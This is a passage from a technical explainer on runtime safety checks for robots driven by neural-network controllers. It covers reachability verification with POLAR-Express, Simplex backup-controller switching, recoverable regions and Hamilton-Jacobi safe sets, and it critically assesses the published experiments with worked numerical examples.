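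However, the robot will not actually keep the same command for the whole horizon. Suppose the Turtlebot is driving straight ahead at 0.22 m/s, and in one second its network will begin a left turn with a radius of 25 cm. The fixed-command method predicts a straight path of 44 cm over the next two seconds. That prediction can be wrong in both directions:

- *A false alarm.* An unsafe region begins 40 cm ahead and extends from 5 cm left of the straight path to 25 cm right of it. The straight path runs into it, so the check fails. The real robot would already be 7.7 cm to the left by then and would miss it.
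- *A missed collision.* Another unsafe region lies between 5 and 30 cm to the left, and between 30 and 55 cm ahead. The straight path misses it and the check passes, but the real robot turns into it after 1.7 seconds.

Repeating the check makes a missed collision less serious. When the network commands the left turn, the next check predicts that the robot will enter the region in 0.73 seconds. That leaves 16 cm, more than the 6.8 cm stopping distance calculated earlier. With a sharper turn or a closer obstacle, the warning might come too late.

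A pass from the fixed-command method therefore proves the robot safe only until the network's next decision, because the network may then change the command. A pass from POLAR-Express also covers later decisions, up to the horizon.

Even a method that needs little computation has to finish on time. One algorithm for this kind of calculation, *face-lifting*, starts with a box around the robot's state and moves each face outward at least as fast as the motion could carry it. The first round uses a few long time steps, and each later round repeats the calculation with twice as many shorter steps to get a more accurate result. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), the original rule was to start another round whenever any time was left. If the time limit is 100 milliseconds and the first four rounds take 5, 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds,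 25 milliseconds remain. The algorithm then starts a fifth round, which takes 80 milliseconds and finishes 55 milliseconds late.

The swarm's measured worst-case times were much longer than the allotted time. The remedy was to fit an exponential curve to the running times so that the program could predict, before starting another round, how long that round would take.

### The Turtlebot experiment

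Yang and colleagues tested POLAR-Express in a simulation running on a laptop with an Intel i7 processor. On the robot's route, they placed obstacles of random size that had not been there when the network was trained. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express calculated the network's reachable set, which is where the network would drive the robot from its current estimated state. If this set overlapped an obstacle, the robot switched to a backup controller that drove around the obstacle counterclockwise. POLAR-Express kept checking the network during the detour, and the network took over again once its reachable set was clear of obstacles.

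With the standard settings, POLAR-Express looked 10 steps ahead and used degree-2 polynomials and order-2 Bernstein polynomials. The published plots show drives with no obstacles, one obstacle and several obstacles. In the last case, the robot switched between the two controllers several times before finishing its route.

The team then varied the number of steps. The last column of the table follows from dividing the backup controller's time by its share.

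| Steps ahead | Time under the backup controller | Share of the drive | Length of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.97 s | 26.97% | 77.8 s |
| 15 | 22.37 s | 27.94% | 80.1 s |
| 20 | 25.19 s | 30.60% | 82.3 s |
| 30 | 28.99 s | 32.46% | 89.3 s |

Tripling the horizon made the drive 11.5 seconds longer, and the backup controller accounts for 8 of those seconds. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the robot used it more. With a longer horizon, the robot detects obstacles earlier and so switches sooner. The over-approximation also accumulates more error, so it can overlap an obstacle that the robot would not have hit. The figures don't separate the two effects, so some of the extra 8 seconds may have come from sensible early switches and the rest from false alarms.

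Only the 10-step horizon met the 0.2-second limit. The time listed for 15 steps is 0.26 seconds, in which the robot can travel 5.7 cm. Horizons of 20 and 30 steps take even longer because each additional step repeats the same calculation. The plots for 30 steps also show fewer checks along the route. In a later guide to POLAR-Express, Yang and colleagues describe the Turtlebot as looking 30 steps ahead, but that setting was too slow for a check every 0.2 seconds.

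At 10 steps, only polynomials of degree 3 or lower were fast enough. The order of the Bernstein polynomials had little effect on the time. These results are averages over 10 drives, so some checks may have taken longer than 0.2 seconds even when the average was below that. A robot that needs every check to finish in time needs a limit on the slowest check, or a rule for what to do when one is late.

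Yang and colleagues don't say how long one step is. If it is 0.2 seconds, like the time between checks, the robot can drive up to 44 cm in 10 steps. If it is 0.05 seconds, like the time between readings in the training data, the robot can drive only 11 cm. In that second case, unless the unsafe region was enlarged to allow for the robot's 10 cm radius, the robot would be almost touching the obstacle when the check first failed.

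### How strong the evidence is

Yang and colleagues write that their method ensured safety throughout the drive with several obstacles, but they give no collision rate and no comparison with the unprotected network or the fixed-command method. Even if the robot had completed ten random drives without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The experiment supports the claim that POLAR-Express can be fast enough for a small robot with a small network, but it doesn't measure how much safer the robot becomes.

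The experiments didn't include a real Turtlebot either. The simulation models only the robot's basic motion, so it doesn't test what happens when wheels slip or motors respond late.

A more basic weakness is that each check starts from the estimated state alone. Because the model includes no disturbance, the true reachable set is then a single path, and an ordinary simulation of the same equations would produce practically the same path in a fraction of the time. The strength of POLAR-Express is that it can cover infinitely many starting states at once, which a check from one state doesn't use.

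### Allowing for error in the estimated state

The check should start from the set $\{\hat{s}\} \oplus E$, where $\hat{s}$ is the estimated state and $E$ contains every possible error. This set contains every state the robot could really be in. Suppose the Turtlebot's position may be off by 5 cm and its heading by 2 degrees. On a straight drive of 44 cm, the heading error moves the robot up to 1.5 cm sideways. The robot's centre could then be up to 6.5 cm to either side of its predicted path, and a check from a single state would miss an unsafe region that begins 4 cm from that path.

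This is still not enough if the network receives the estimated position, as the Turtlebot's does, because every decision uses a new estimate with a new error. The verifier must therefore enlarge the network's input by $E$ in every period, while the motion continues from the true state.

The single-neuron controller from the hand calculation shows the difference. Suppose the estimate is $x = 1$ cm and may be off by 1 cm in either direction. After ten control periods, the three versions of the check give these results:

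| What the check allows for | Predicted position |
|---|---|
| No error | 26.4 cm |
| An error in the first estimate only | 26.1 to 26.8 cm |
| An error in every estimate | 25.4 to 27.4 cm |

If an unsafe region begins at 27 cm, only the last version reports the danger, and the danger is real. If the robot starts at 2 cm and every estimate is 1 cm too low, the network always drives it slightly too fast, and it enters the region during the tenth period.

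This calculation is still needed even if the unsafe region is enlarged by the localisation error. A fixed margin can cover an error in the starting position, but it doesn't account for the wrong commands that error causes.

The robot keeps moving during a check, which creates another kind of error. If the backup controller is driving at 0.22 m/s and checking the learned controller takes 0.15 seconds, the robot has moved up to 3.3 cm when the result arrives. If the robot then switches back, the learned controller starts from a state that the check may not have covered. The verifier should instead begin with all the states the robot could be in when the calculation ends.

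The Turtlebot's localisation program produces a cloud of likely positions but no firm limit on the error, so it does not directly give the set $E$. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) uses an *interval observer*, a program that combines noisy measurements with a model of the motion to calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the state. The bounds are valid only if the noise and disturbances stay within their assumed limits. Lan's monitor uses them to predict the next control step, a much shorter horizon than the Turtlebot's.

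A larger starting set also makes false alarms more likely, because more neurons have an input range that includes the kink at zero. Splitting the set into smaller pieces and checking each one can reduce the excess, but MIT Communication Lab's *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* (2025) warns that this scales poorly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of the Turtlebot's three variables gives 8 pieces, while a system with 12 variables would have 4,096. Even 8 pieces would be a problem for a laptop that can barely finish one check in time, unless it can run several at once.

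Yang and colleagues suggest saving some of this time by running the verifier only when needed. For example, if the nearest unsafe region is 60 cm away and the robot can travel only 44 cm within the horizon, the robot is safe for that long whatever the network outputs, so it can skip the check.

### Closed-loop verifiers in 2026

Closed-loop verifiers can still solve only small problems. The POLAR-Express benchmarks have 2 to 12 state variables, and their networks have two or three hidden layers of 16 to 100 neurons each. Many of these calculations are far too slow to run during a drive. One example in the guide by Yang and colleagues has only two state variables and a network with two layers of 20 neurons, yet checking 35 steps with degree-6 polynomials took 11 seconds, or 55 of the Turtlebot's control periods.

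Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that scalability is the central obstacle and that the best verifiers cannot yet handle the networks and motion equations of real autonomous systems. They think programs such as POLAR-Express, which carry sets of possible states forward step by step, lose too much precision. They describe other methods, which turn the network and the motion into one large optimisation problem, as more precise but unable to scale to large networks.

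Verifiers that check a network on its own have advanced further. They bound each neuron's output between two straight lines, combine the lines into limits on the network's output, and use graphics processors to do this for many cases at once. If the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem. For a ReLU neuron whose input might be positive or negative, it examines the two cases separately, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, continues until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample.

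Akinwande and colleagues extend it to the closed loop by also enclosing the motion equations between flat surfaces. For example, when the robot's heading is between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, $\cos\theta$ lies between the constants 0.88 and 1, a gap of 0.12. Splitting the range at zero and using sloping lines in each half reduces the gap to 0.03. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can make such splits in either the motion equations or a neuron, and the paper reports significant improvements over earlier verifiers.

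CLIPPER's guarantee covers the robot only at separate time steps, while POLAR-Express's also covers the time between them. At 0.22 m/s, the Turtlebot moves 4.4 cm in each 0.2-second step, so it could cut across the corner of an unsafe region without being inside it at any step. Enlarging the region by 2.2 cm would prevent this, because the robot is always within that distance of a checked position.

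## Switching to a backup controller when the check fails

A failed check helps only if the robot has something else it can do. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the Turtlebot switched to a second controller that drove it around the obstacle. Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

- The *learned controller* drives whenever possible. Nobody has proved it safe.
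- The *backup controller* is simpler and slower, and its job is to avoid collisions.
- The *switching rule* decides in every control period which of the two drives.

Musau and colleagues compare switching to a backup controller to a driving instructor's car, with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student can drive badly as long as the instructor can still step in. Never letting the student drive would easily keep the car safe, so the hard part is finding a rule for stepping in as rarely as possible but never too late.

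The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 5,000 metres to less than 2,500 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 1,000 metres above the ground.

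### The condition for lasting safety

Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a wide box 0.9 metres away and can brake at 1 m/s². A check with a horizon of 0.5 seconds passes, because the robot will travel only 0.75 metres in that time. But the robot needs $1.5^2/2 = 1.125$ metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the box 0.83 seconds later at 0.67 m/s. If it brakes only when the check fails, 0.75 metres from the box, it hits the box at 0.87 m/s.

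The check showed that the robot would not collide within half a second. It did not show whether the backup controller could still prevent a collision afterwards, which is the information required for the switching rule.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, state the right condition using a *recoverable region* $S$. This is a set of states from which the backup controller keeps the robot safe for unlimited time. It must contain no unsafe states, and the backup controller must never take the robot out of it:

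$$S \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad R^{\text{backup}}_{[0,\infty)}(S) \subseteq S.$$

If the robot is in state $x$ and the learned controller proposes the command $u$, the robot may carry it out for one control period $\delta$ only if

$$R^{u}_{[0,\delta]}(x) \cap U = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad R^{u}_{\delta}(x) \subseteq S.$$

The robot must not collide during the period, and at the end the backup controller must still be able to keep the robot safe.

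If the robot starts in $S$, it stays safe indefinitely. When the proposed command passes the test, the robot is in $S$ again one period later. When the command fails, the backup controller takes over and keeps the robot in $S$. Either way, the robot begins the next period in $S$, where the same argument applies. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if they are random.

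Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the backup controller brakes, and the control period is 0.05 seconds. The robot travels 7.5 cm under the learned controller during one period, then needs 1.125 metres to stop. It may therefore continue under the learned controller only if the box is more than 1.2 metres away. If the box is 1.15 metres away, the learned controller's command fails the check, and the robot brakes immediately and stops 2.5 cm short of the box. The margin that Mitsch and colleagues proved for stationary obstacles is the same condition, with extra distance in case the robot accelerates before it brakes.

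A plain collision check can give the same protection if its horizon is long enough. In this example 0.8 seconds is enough, because the robot travels 1.2 metres in that time. But at 3 m/s the same robot would need a horizon of 1.55 seconds, so with any fixed horizon there is a speed above which the check fails too late to prevent a collision.

### Inevitable collision states

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s toward a wide box 0.9 metres away is already in an inevitable collision state, even though it hasn't touched anything. The Turtlebot is in the same kind of state when the panel falls 2 cm in front of it.

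Hobbs and colleagues work out these states for a car that drives straight at a wall. At a distance $d$, with a braking rate $b$, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2bd}.$$

If a car has 0.9 metres in which to stop and can brake at 1 m/s², braking will prevent a crash at speeds below 1.34 m/s. Above that speed, the car will crash whatever it does.

Removing all collision states and inevitable collision states leaves the *viability kernel*, the largest region in which some controller could keep the robot safe. A backup controller's recoverable region is usually smaller. Suppose the obstacle 0.9 metres ahead is a thin post, and the car can turn on a circle with a 1-metre radius at its current speed. If it starts turning at once, its centre stays at least 34 cm from the post, which is enough clearance for a car 50 cm long and 30 cm wide. If the backup controller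 can only brake, the car would hit the post, so the state lies outside that controller's recoverable region even though the collision is avoidable. With a backup controller that can also steer, the learned controller could stay in charge for longer.

Other moving objects can also create inevitable collision states. Musau and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly swerves into the robot's path. To rule out such states completely, a program would have to predict the motion of the robot and everything around it indefinitely, which is impossible in practice. Musau and colleagues suggest using a longer prediction horizon to make such states less likely. The problem is much easier when the obstacles are stationary, because a robot that stops without touching anything stays safe.

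### Checking the condition during a drive

An engineer could compute the recoverable region before deployment and store it on the robot. This makes the check very fast, but the stored region accounts only for the obstacles known when it was computed. If someone later adds a box, the backup controller may hit it when starting from some of the stored states.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that suits new obstacles better, in which the robot calculates the backup controller's path afresh each time:

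1. Predict where the learned controller's command will take the robot by the end of the period.
2. From there, predict the robot's path under the backup controller until it stands still.
3. Compare the whole path with the current unsafe region.
4. If the path is clear, carry out the learned controller's command. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller now.

A new box changes only the unsafe region in step 3. The calculation covers perhaps two seconds of motion, but the guarantee has no time limit, because the path ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such states a *backup set*. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup set could consist of circles it can safely fly, and a spacecraft could use safe orbits.

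If the robot's position or brakes are uncertain, a single predicted path is not a proof, so step 2 has to produce a reachable set for the backup controller, as POLAR-Express does for a network. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes less accurate as the path gets longer.

### When the learned controller takes over again

If the learned controller takes over again as soon as one of its commands passes the check, the robot may switch between controllers many times a second. This can wear out motors and give passengers a jerky ride. Many systems therefore wait before switching back. Musau and colleagues let the learned controller drive again only after its commands have passed for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. During that time, the program keeps checking the commands the learned controller would have given.

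The safety proof allows a switch in any period, so it doesn't require the delay, which can greatly reduce how often the learned controller drives. If every 31st command failed the check, about 97 per cent would pass, but the learned controller would almost never drive.

Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to adjust the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that search for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. For example, a filter might widen a turn slightly where a switching rule would trigger hard braking.

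### The racing car with and without switching

Musau and colleagues tested a Simplex architecture on their one-tenth-scale racing car. The learned controller was DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images into steering angles. They trained it to imitate a path-following program that keeps the car in the middle of an empty track, so its training included no obstacles. They also tested the path-following program and a *gap follower*, which steers towards the widest opening it can find and won a 2019 competition for these cars.

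The backup controller was a cautious version of the gap follower. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if anything came within half a metre. The switching rule checked whether the car would collide within 1 second if it kept its current command. It did not test whether the backup controller could still avoid a collision afterwards. Each check had 25 milliseconds of computing time within a 50-millisecond control period.

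The team ran five one-minute simulations for each setting, first without switching and then with it. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s and used the gap follower. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car driven by the camera network collided. The study lists two or three "opponents", but a footnote limits the track to two or three vehicles, so the opponent counts probably include the tested car.

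| "Opponents" | Speed | Obstacles, no switching | Obstacles, switching | No obstacles, no switching | No obstacles, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 m/s | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 m/s | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Switching clearly helped the camera network. But with only five runs per setting, a result of 0 per cent is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Adding up all the settings gives a more reliable comparison:

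| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, switching |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The study reports that collisions decreased meaningfully for both the camera network and the gap follower, but its figures show an increase for the gap follower. With switching, all ten of the gap follower's collisions happened at 0.5 m/s with two "opponents", one in every run, whether or not there were obstacles on the track. It had no collisions in that setting without switching.

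Musau and colleagues don't explain this result. Bad luck is an unlikely cause, because the share of commands that passed the check was almost identical in all ten runs, at about 17.5 per cent. Faster cars may have run into the backup controller's slow car from behind, but the backup controller was just as slow in the settings without collisions, so its speed can't be the whole explanation. The result shows that switching controllers can make things worse. The check predicts only that the main controller's current command may lead to a collision, and the backup controller's command may be more dangerous.

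All 22 collisions with switching occurred in the settings with two opponents, which is odd because more traffic should be harder to handle. In later runs, the team eliminated the collisions by making the horizon much longer, but the backup controller then drove far more of the time.

The percentage of commands that pass the check is a poor measure of safety. At 0.5 m/s among obstacles, about 97 per cent of the path follower's commands passed, but without switching to the backup controller it crashed in all ten runs. The gap follower drives close to walls and other cars, so many more of its commands failed, but it crashed far less often.

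### The earlier runs with traffic cones

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues had already tested four learned controllers, including the same camera network, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. All four learned to drive on an empty track. The team then placed six traffic cones at random and gave the checking program the cones' exact positions, so the experiment didn't test obstacle detection.

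Collisions occurred in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, some with cones and some without. The study counts the other 93.5 per cent as successes in preventing unsafe behaviour. But it doesn't report how often collisions occurred when the same controllers ran without switching, so readers can't tell how many collisions the backup controller prevented.

More than half of the collisions, 53, happened at 1.5 m/s with the two networks trained by imitation. The 1-second horizon probably contributed. The team had chosen it by measuring how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s, but friction in the simulator differs from friction on the real track, and safe driving in the simulator requires a longer horizon. They kept 1 second so that the simulated and real runs would be comparable.

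The camera network drove less of the time when there were cones on the track. Its share of the driving time fell from 94 to 78 per cent at 0.5 m/s and from 53 to 38 per cent at 1.5 m/s. A network trained to finish laps as fast as possible drove only about 9 per cent of the time at 1.5 m/s, with or without cones.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a small laboratory track without obstacles. Most of this track was less than a metre wide, so the walls were nearly always within reach of the predicted path. On average, the learned controllers drove only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. A slow gap follower drove the rest of the time, so the result is mostly evidence about how that controller performs on an empty track.

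### Model uncertainty and late checks

Musau and colleagues had estimated three constants in the car's motion model from test drives. To test the effect of uncertainty in these constants, they replaced each one with a range and repeated the simulations with the camera network. The results in the table are for a car with exact position data.

| Uncertainty in the constants | Size of the reachable set | Time under the camera network |
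|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.6 times as large | 80% |
| 20% | 5.0 times as large | 63% |
| 30% | 8.3 times as large | 45% |
| 45% | 16.5 times as large | 38% |

At first the larger set makes no difference, presumably because it still fits on the track. Beyond about 15 per cent uncertainty, it starts to overlap walls and other cars, and the backup controller drives more and more. Measuring the constants more accurately would therefore let the learned controller drive more, though a car whose constants are already known to within 10 per cent would gain almost nothing. The set grows more slowly than exponentially in these figures, although the study calls its growth exponential. Each additional 5 per cent of uncertainty multiplies the set's size by a smaller factor, from 1.7 at the beginning to 1.2 at the end.

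A late check is a separate problem from a failed one, because the robot may have to act before it has the result. On the laptop that ran the simulations, between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent of checks exceeded the 25-millisecond limit. At 20 checks a second, that is roughly one late check every two seconds. Most late checks were probably harmless, because the longest check in a run took 28 milliseconds on average and the control period is 50 milliseconds.

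On the car's own computer, at most 0.03 per cent of checks were late. That computer was no faster, but the program stops a calculation as soon as it finds an overlap, and it found one very often on the narrow real track. The longest checks there varied widely between runs, and some may have taken close to the full 50 milliseconds. Musau and colleagues used an ordinary version of Linux, which can't guarantee that a program finishes on time. A safe design could treat every late check as a failed one and switch to the backup controller, provided that controller can still cope at that moment.

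### Backup controllers without a proof

Neither of the two main experiments includes a proof that the backup controller is safe. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it is safe and that their car could enter an inevitable collision state. Yang and colleagues' backup controller drives the Turtlebot counterclockwise around an obstacle, so the robot passes it on the right. If a wall stands 15 cm to the right of the obstacle, the 20 cm wide robot can't get through.

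Without a proof for the backup controller, the recoverable region is unknown, and there is no basis for arguing that the robot will stay safe. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise many earlier studies of Simplex for assuming a verified backup controller and a correct switching rule, although these are the hardest parts to build.

Mitsch and colleagues have already given the proof for a robot that brakes in front of stationary obstacles. More capable backup controllers need their own proofs.

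### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues verify the backup controller for a small set of starting states before deployment. Their program computes all the states the backup controller can reach from there, until further steps add no new ones. If none of these states is unsafe, they form the first recoverable region.

That region is usually much smaller than it could be, so the robot would switch to the backup controller more often than necessary. The program therefore tries to enlarge the region during operation, but only where the learned controller's commands would take the robot. When a proposed command would take the robot outside the region, the program checks whether the backup controller would return it from that new state without passing through an unsafe one. If so, the program adds the new state and every state on the way back. It also adds a small neighbourhood of the new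 state, so that it doesn't have to repeat the proof for every slightly different state.

The paper illustrates this with a single number $x$, which could be a vehicle's position across a road, that must stay between −3 and 8. The learned controller's goal is to make $x$ as high as possible. The backup controller normally moves $x$ down when $x$ is between 0 and 5, but at 5 or above it keeps $x$ moving in its current direction, which is a design flaw.

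1. The first recoverable region extends from −1 to 2.
2. The learned controller wants to move from 2 to 4. From 4 the backup controller would move back down, so the program extends the region to 4.
3. The learned controller then wants to move to 6. From there the backup controller would continue upward and exceed the limit of 8, so the proof fails.
4. The program searches for a short sequence of commands that would work. It finds "down, down", which brings $x$ from 6 back to 4. It adds this exception to the backup controller and extends the region to 6.
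5. A second repair of this kind extends the region to 8, the edge of what is allowed.

If both the proof and the repair fail, or the program reaches its step limit, the backup controller takes over. A robot with too little computing power can save the difficult states and analyse them later. Until then, it uses the backup controller in those states, which reduces performance but not safety.

These proofs assume that the unsafe states do not change. If someone puts a box on the road, the program has to rule out every state in which the vehicle touches the box, and then every state from which the backup controller would reach one already ruled out. Until then, the switching rule may let the learned controller drive the vehicle to a place from which the backup controller would hit the box. The method also handles only linear equations of motion. The Turtlebot's equations contain a sine and a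 cosine, so someone would first have to enclose them in a linear approximation.

### Repairing the learned controller

If the learned controller often fails the check in similar situations, it may be better to correct it than to interrupt it every time. Forbidding the last command before the collision wouldn't help the robot that is 0.9 metres from the wide box at 1.5 m/s, because every command is bad at that point. Its mistake was not slowing down earlier.

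Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a program called ReachECO that looks for the earlier mistake. It works on a special kind of learned controller, which divides all possible states into a finite number of cells and gives one fixed command in each. The repair goes as follows:

1. The program computes the reachable set step by step until part of it becomes unsafe.
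2. It goes back to the cells just before the failure and looks for other commands that would avoid it.
3. If there are none, it goes back one more step and looks for commands that keep the robot safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a solution or arrives at the starting states.
4. Different failures may require different commands in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one set of commands that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller.
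5. The program changes those cells and continues the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The program can also record states from which it has shown that a collision is unavoidable, so it doesn't search them again. If it finishes with a repaired controller, that controller has a valid safety proof; otherwise, the program returns "unknown".

In one test, a car had to follow another car that drove at a constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the collision states, and 2 seconds when it was also given the inevitable collision states. The repaired controllers also scored higher on the original task. Kresse and colleagues also tried to make conventional neural networks safe through further training, again using only the collision states. None of those networks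 avoided every collision in the test runs.

Another controller had driven a simulated car 1,000 times without unsafe behaviour, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The possible collision may have been a rare but real danger that the 1,000 drives missed, or a false alarm caused by over-approximation. If it was a false alarm, the repair made the controller easier to verify but no safer.

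The method doesn't apply to the camera network or to the Turtlebot's network, because neither divides its inputs into cells. Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few state variables, and they name larger systems as the main challenge. The method is also too slow to use during a drive. The 42 seconds it took on a server with a powerful graphics processor equal 210 of the Turtlebot's control periods. A robot could stop in front of an unfamiliar box and wait for a repair, but it needs a working backup controller to stop there safely.

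## Safety when part of the surroundings is unseen

A box behind a half-open door produces no sensor readings, so no program creates an unsafe region for it. If a robot checks its path only against detected obstacles, it will accept a path through that doorway.

The cautious remedy is for the robot to record its *known free space* $M$, the area its sensors have shown to be empty, and treat everything else as an obstacle. The floor behind the door then counts as an obstacle until the sensors show that it is empty. This rule doesn't help with a glass panel that a laser scanner fails to detect, because the robot would add the floor behind the glass to $M$.

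The robot's size and the measurement errors now reduce the free space instead of enlarging the obstacles. With the 23 cm margin calculated earlier for the cardboard box on each side, an 80 cm doorway leaves a strip 34 cm wide for the robot's centre.

### A number for every state

A robot can be inside its known free space and still be bound to leave it, because it can no longer stop in time.

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, identify such states with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. They begin with a function $l(x)$ that gives the robot's distance from the edge of the free space, positive inside and negative outside. From this they calculate a *value function* $V(x)$, the lowest value $l$ will reach if the robot starts in state $x$ and always chooses the best command while the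 disturbance is always the worst possible.

For a robot driving in a straight line with no disturbance, $V$ is its current distance to the edge minus its braking distance. A robot that drives at 0.6 m/s and can brake at 0.4 m/s² needs 0.45 m to stop, so $V$ is 0.55 m when the edge is 1 m away, zero at 0.45 m and −0.15 m at 0.3 m. States with a positive value form the *safe set* $W$, and the rest form the *backward reachable set*, from which the robot may be unable to avoid leaving the free space.

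For more complicated motion, a program divides the possible states into a grid and sets $V = l$ everywhere. It then repeats the following update until the values stop changing:

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V(x') \Big\}.$$

Here $x'$ is the state a short time later, after command $u$ and disturbance $d$. A state's value therefore cannot exceed its present distance from the edge or the best value the robot can guarantee at the next step. As the time step shrinks to zero, this update becomes a differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

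The value function also provides a backup controller, which chooses the command

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

This is the command that raises $V$ fastest, or lowers it most slowly, under the worst disturbance. Engineers don't have to design a separate backup controller and prove that it works, which the Simplex architecture requires.

### The procedure during a drive

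Bajcsy and colleagues use these calculations as follows:

1. The robot starts in a small region that is known to be empty. In their main simulation, this is a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres.
2. The program treats everything outside the region as an obstacle and calculates $V$ and $W$.
3. The robot's ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, drives as long as the state is inside $W$. At the boundary of $W$, the backup controller takes over and steers the robot back inside.
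4. Meanwhile, the sensors show more of the floor to be empty, and the program adds it to the known free space.
5. The program calculates a new $V$ and $W$ for the larger space, and the robot continues with these until it reaches its goal.

Safety carries over from one calculation to the next because nothing in the scene moves, so floor that was empty stays empty. If $M_1$ is the free space at one update and $M_2$ the free space at the next, $M_1$ is contained in $M_2$. Any sequence of commands that keeps the robot inside $M_1$ also keeps it inside $M_2$, and therefore

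$$M_1 \subseteq M_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_1 \subseteq W_2.$$

A robot in the old safe set when the update arrives is also in the new one, so a late update is harmless. Until it arrives, the old safe set remains valid, and at worst the robot turns back at a boundary it could have crossed. In Yang and colleagues' Turtlebot experiment, by contrast, a late check could lead to a collision.

### Making the update faster

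Late updates still slow the robot down, and the full calculation takes a long time. With 100 grid values for each state variable, the grid has a million cells for a robot with three variables and a trillion for one with six.

Bajcsy and colleagues save time in two ways. Their *warm start* keeps the old values of $V$ and resets only the newly discovered free cells to $l$. The result may be too low but is never too high, because every cell starts at or below $l$, and lower starting values can't lead to higher final ones. Their *local update* recomputes only the cells on a list, which starts with the new free cells and their neighbours. After each round, the program removes the cells whose values didn't change and adds the neighbours of the rest, until the list is empty.

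The table shows the average time per update for a simulated car with three state variables. The car used either a LiDAR with a 3-metre range or a camera with a 60-degree view and a 20-metre range. One planner searches a tree of random paths, and the other fits smooth curves.

| Sensor and planner | Full calculation | Warm start | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random tree | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.60 s |
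| Camera, smooth curves | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.90 s |
| LiDAR, random tree | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.11 s |
| LiDAR, smooth curves | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.16 s |

The local update wrongly excluded only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of states from the safe set. The times are for an ordinary desktop computer running MATLAB without parallel processing, so a better implementation could be much faster.

### Results and assumptions

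The simulated car had to get around one obstacle that it didn't know about at the start. It reached its goal without a collision for every combination of sensor, planner and update method. The backup controller intervened more often with the camera, because its narrow view left more of the surroundings unknown.

The team then tested a learned planner, a neural network that turns a camera image and a goal position into the next place to drive to. In a simulation based on scans of real buildings, the planner drove the robot into a door when it ran without the safety calculation. With the calculation, the robot stopped advancing near the door, turned on the spot to see more of the room, and then drove through. In a test with the same planner on a real TurtleBot 2, the robot hit a chair when the planner drove alone, but reached its goal when the backup controller could intervene.

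These are demonstrations in a few scenes, so they don't give a collision rate. The guarantee itself depends on these assumptions:

- Nothing in the scene moves except the robot.
- The sensors make no mistakes within their range.
- The robot knows its own state exactly.
- The disturbance stays within its stated limits.
- The region around the starting position really is empty.

The hardware test largely avoided the second assumption. The team mapped the room in advance because mapping during the drive caused long delays and errors. During the test, the program revealed only the part of this map in the camera's view. The robot estimated its state from odometry, which is never exact.

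The grid also adds small numerical errors, so Bajcsy and colleagues recommend switching to the backup controller while $V$ is still somewhat above zero. This is sensible, but a margin chosen by experience is not guaranteed to exceed the errors.

### How fast a robot may drive for the distance it can see

If a robot can see a distance $R$ ahead of its front edge, the cautious rule limits its speed, because it must be able to stop within $R$. At constant speed, its stopping distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance, so the fastest permitted speed satisfies

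$$\varepsilon v + \frac{v^2}{2b} = R.$$

Solving this for $v$ gives

$$v = -b\varepsilon + \sqrt{b^2\varepsilon^2 + 2bR}.$$

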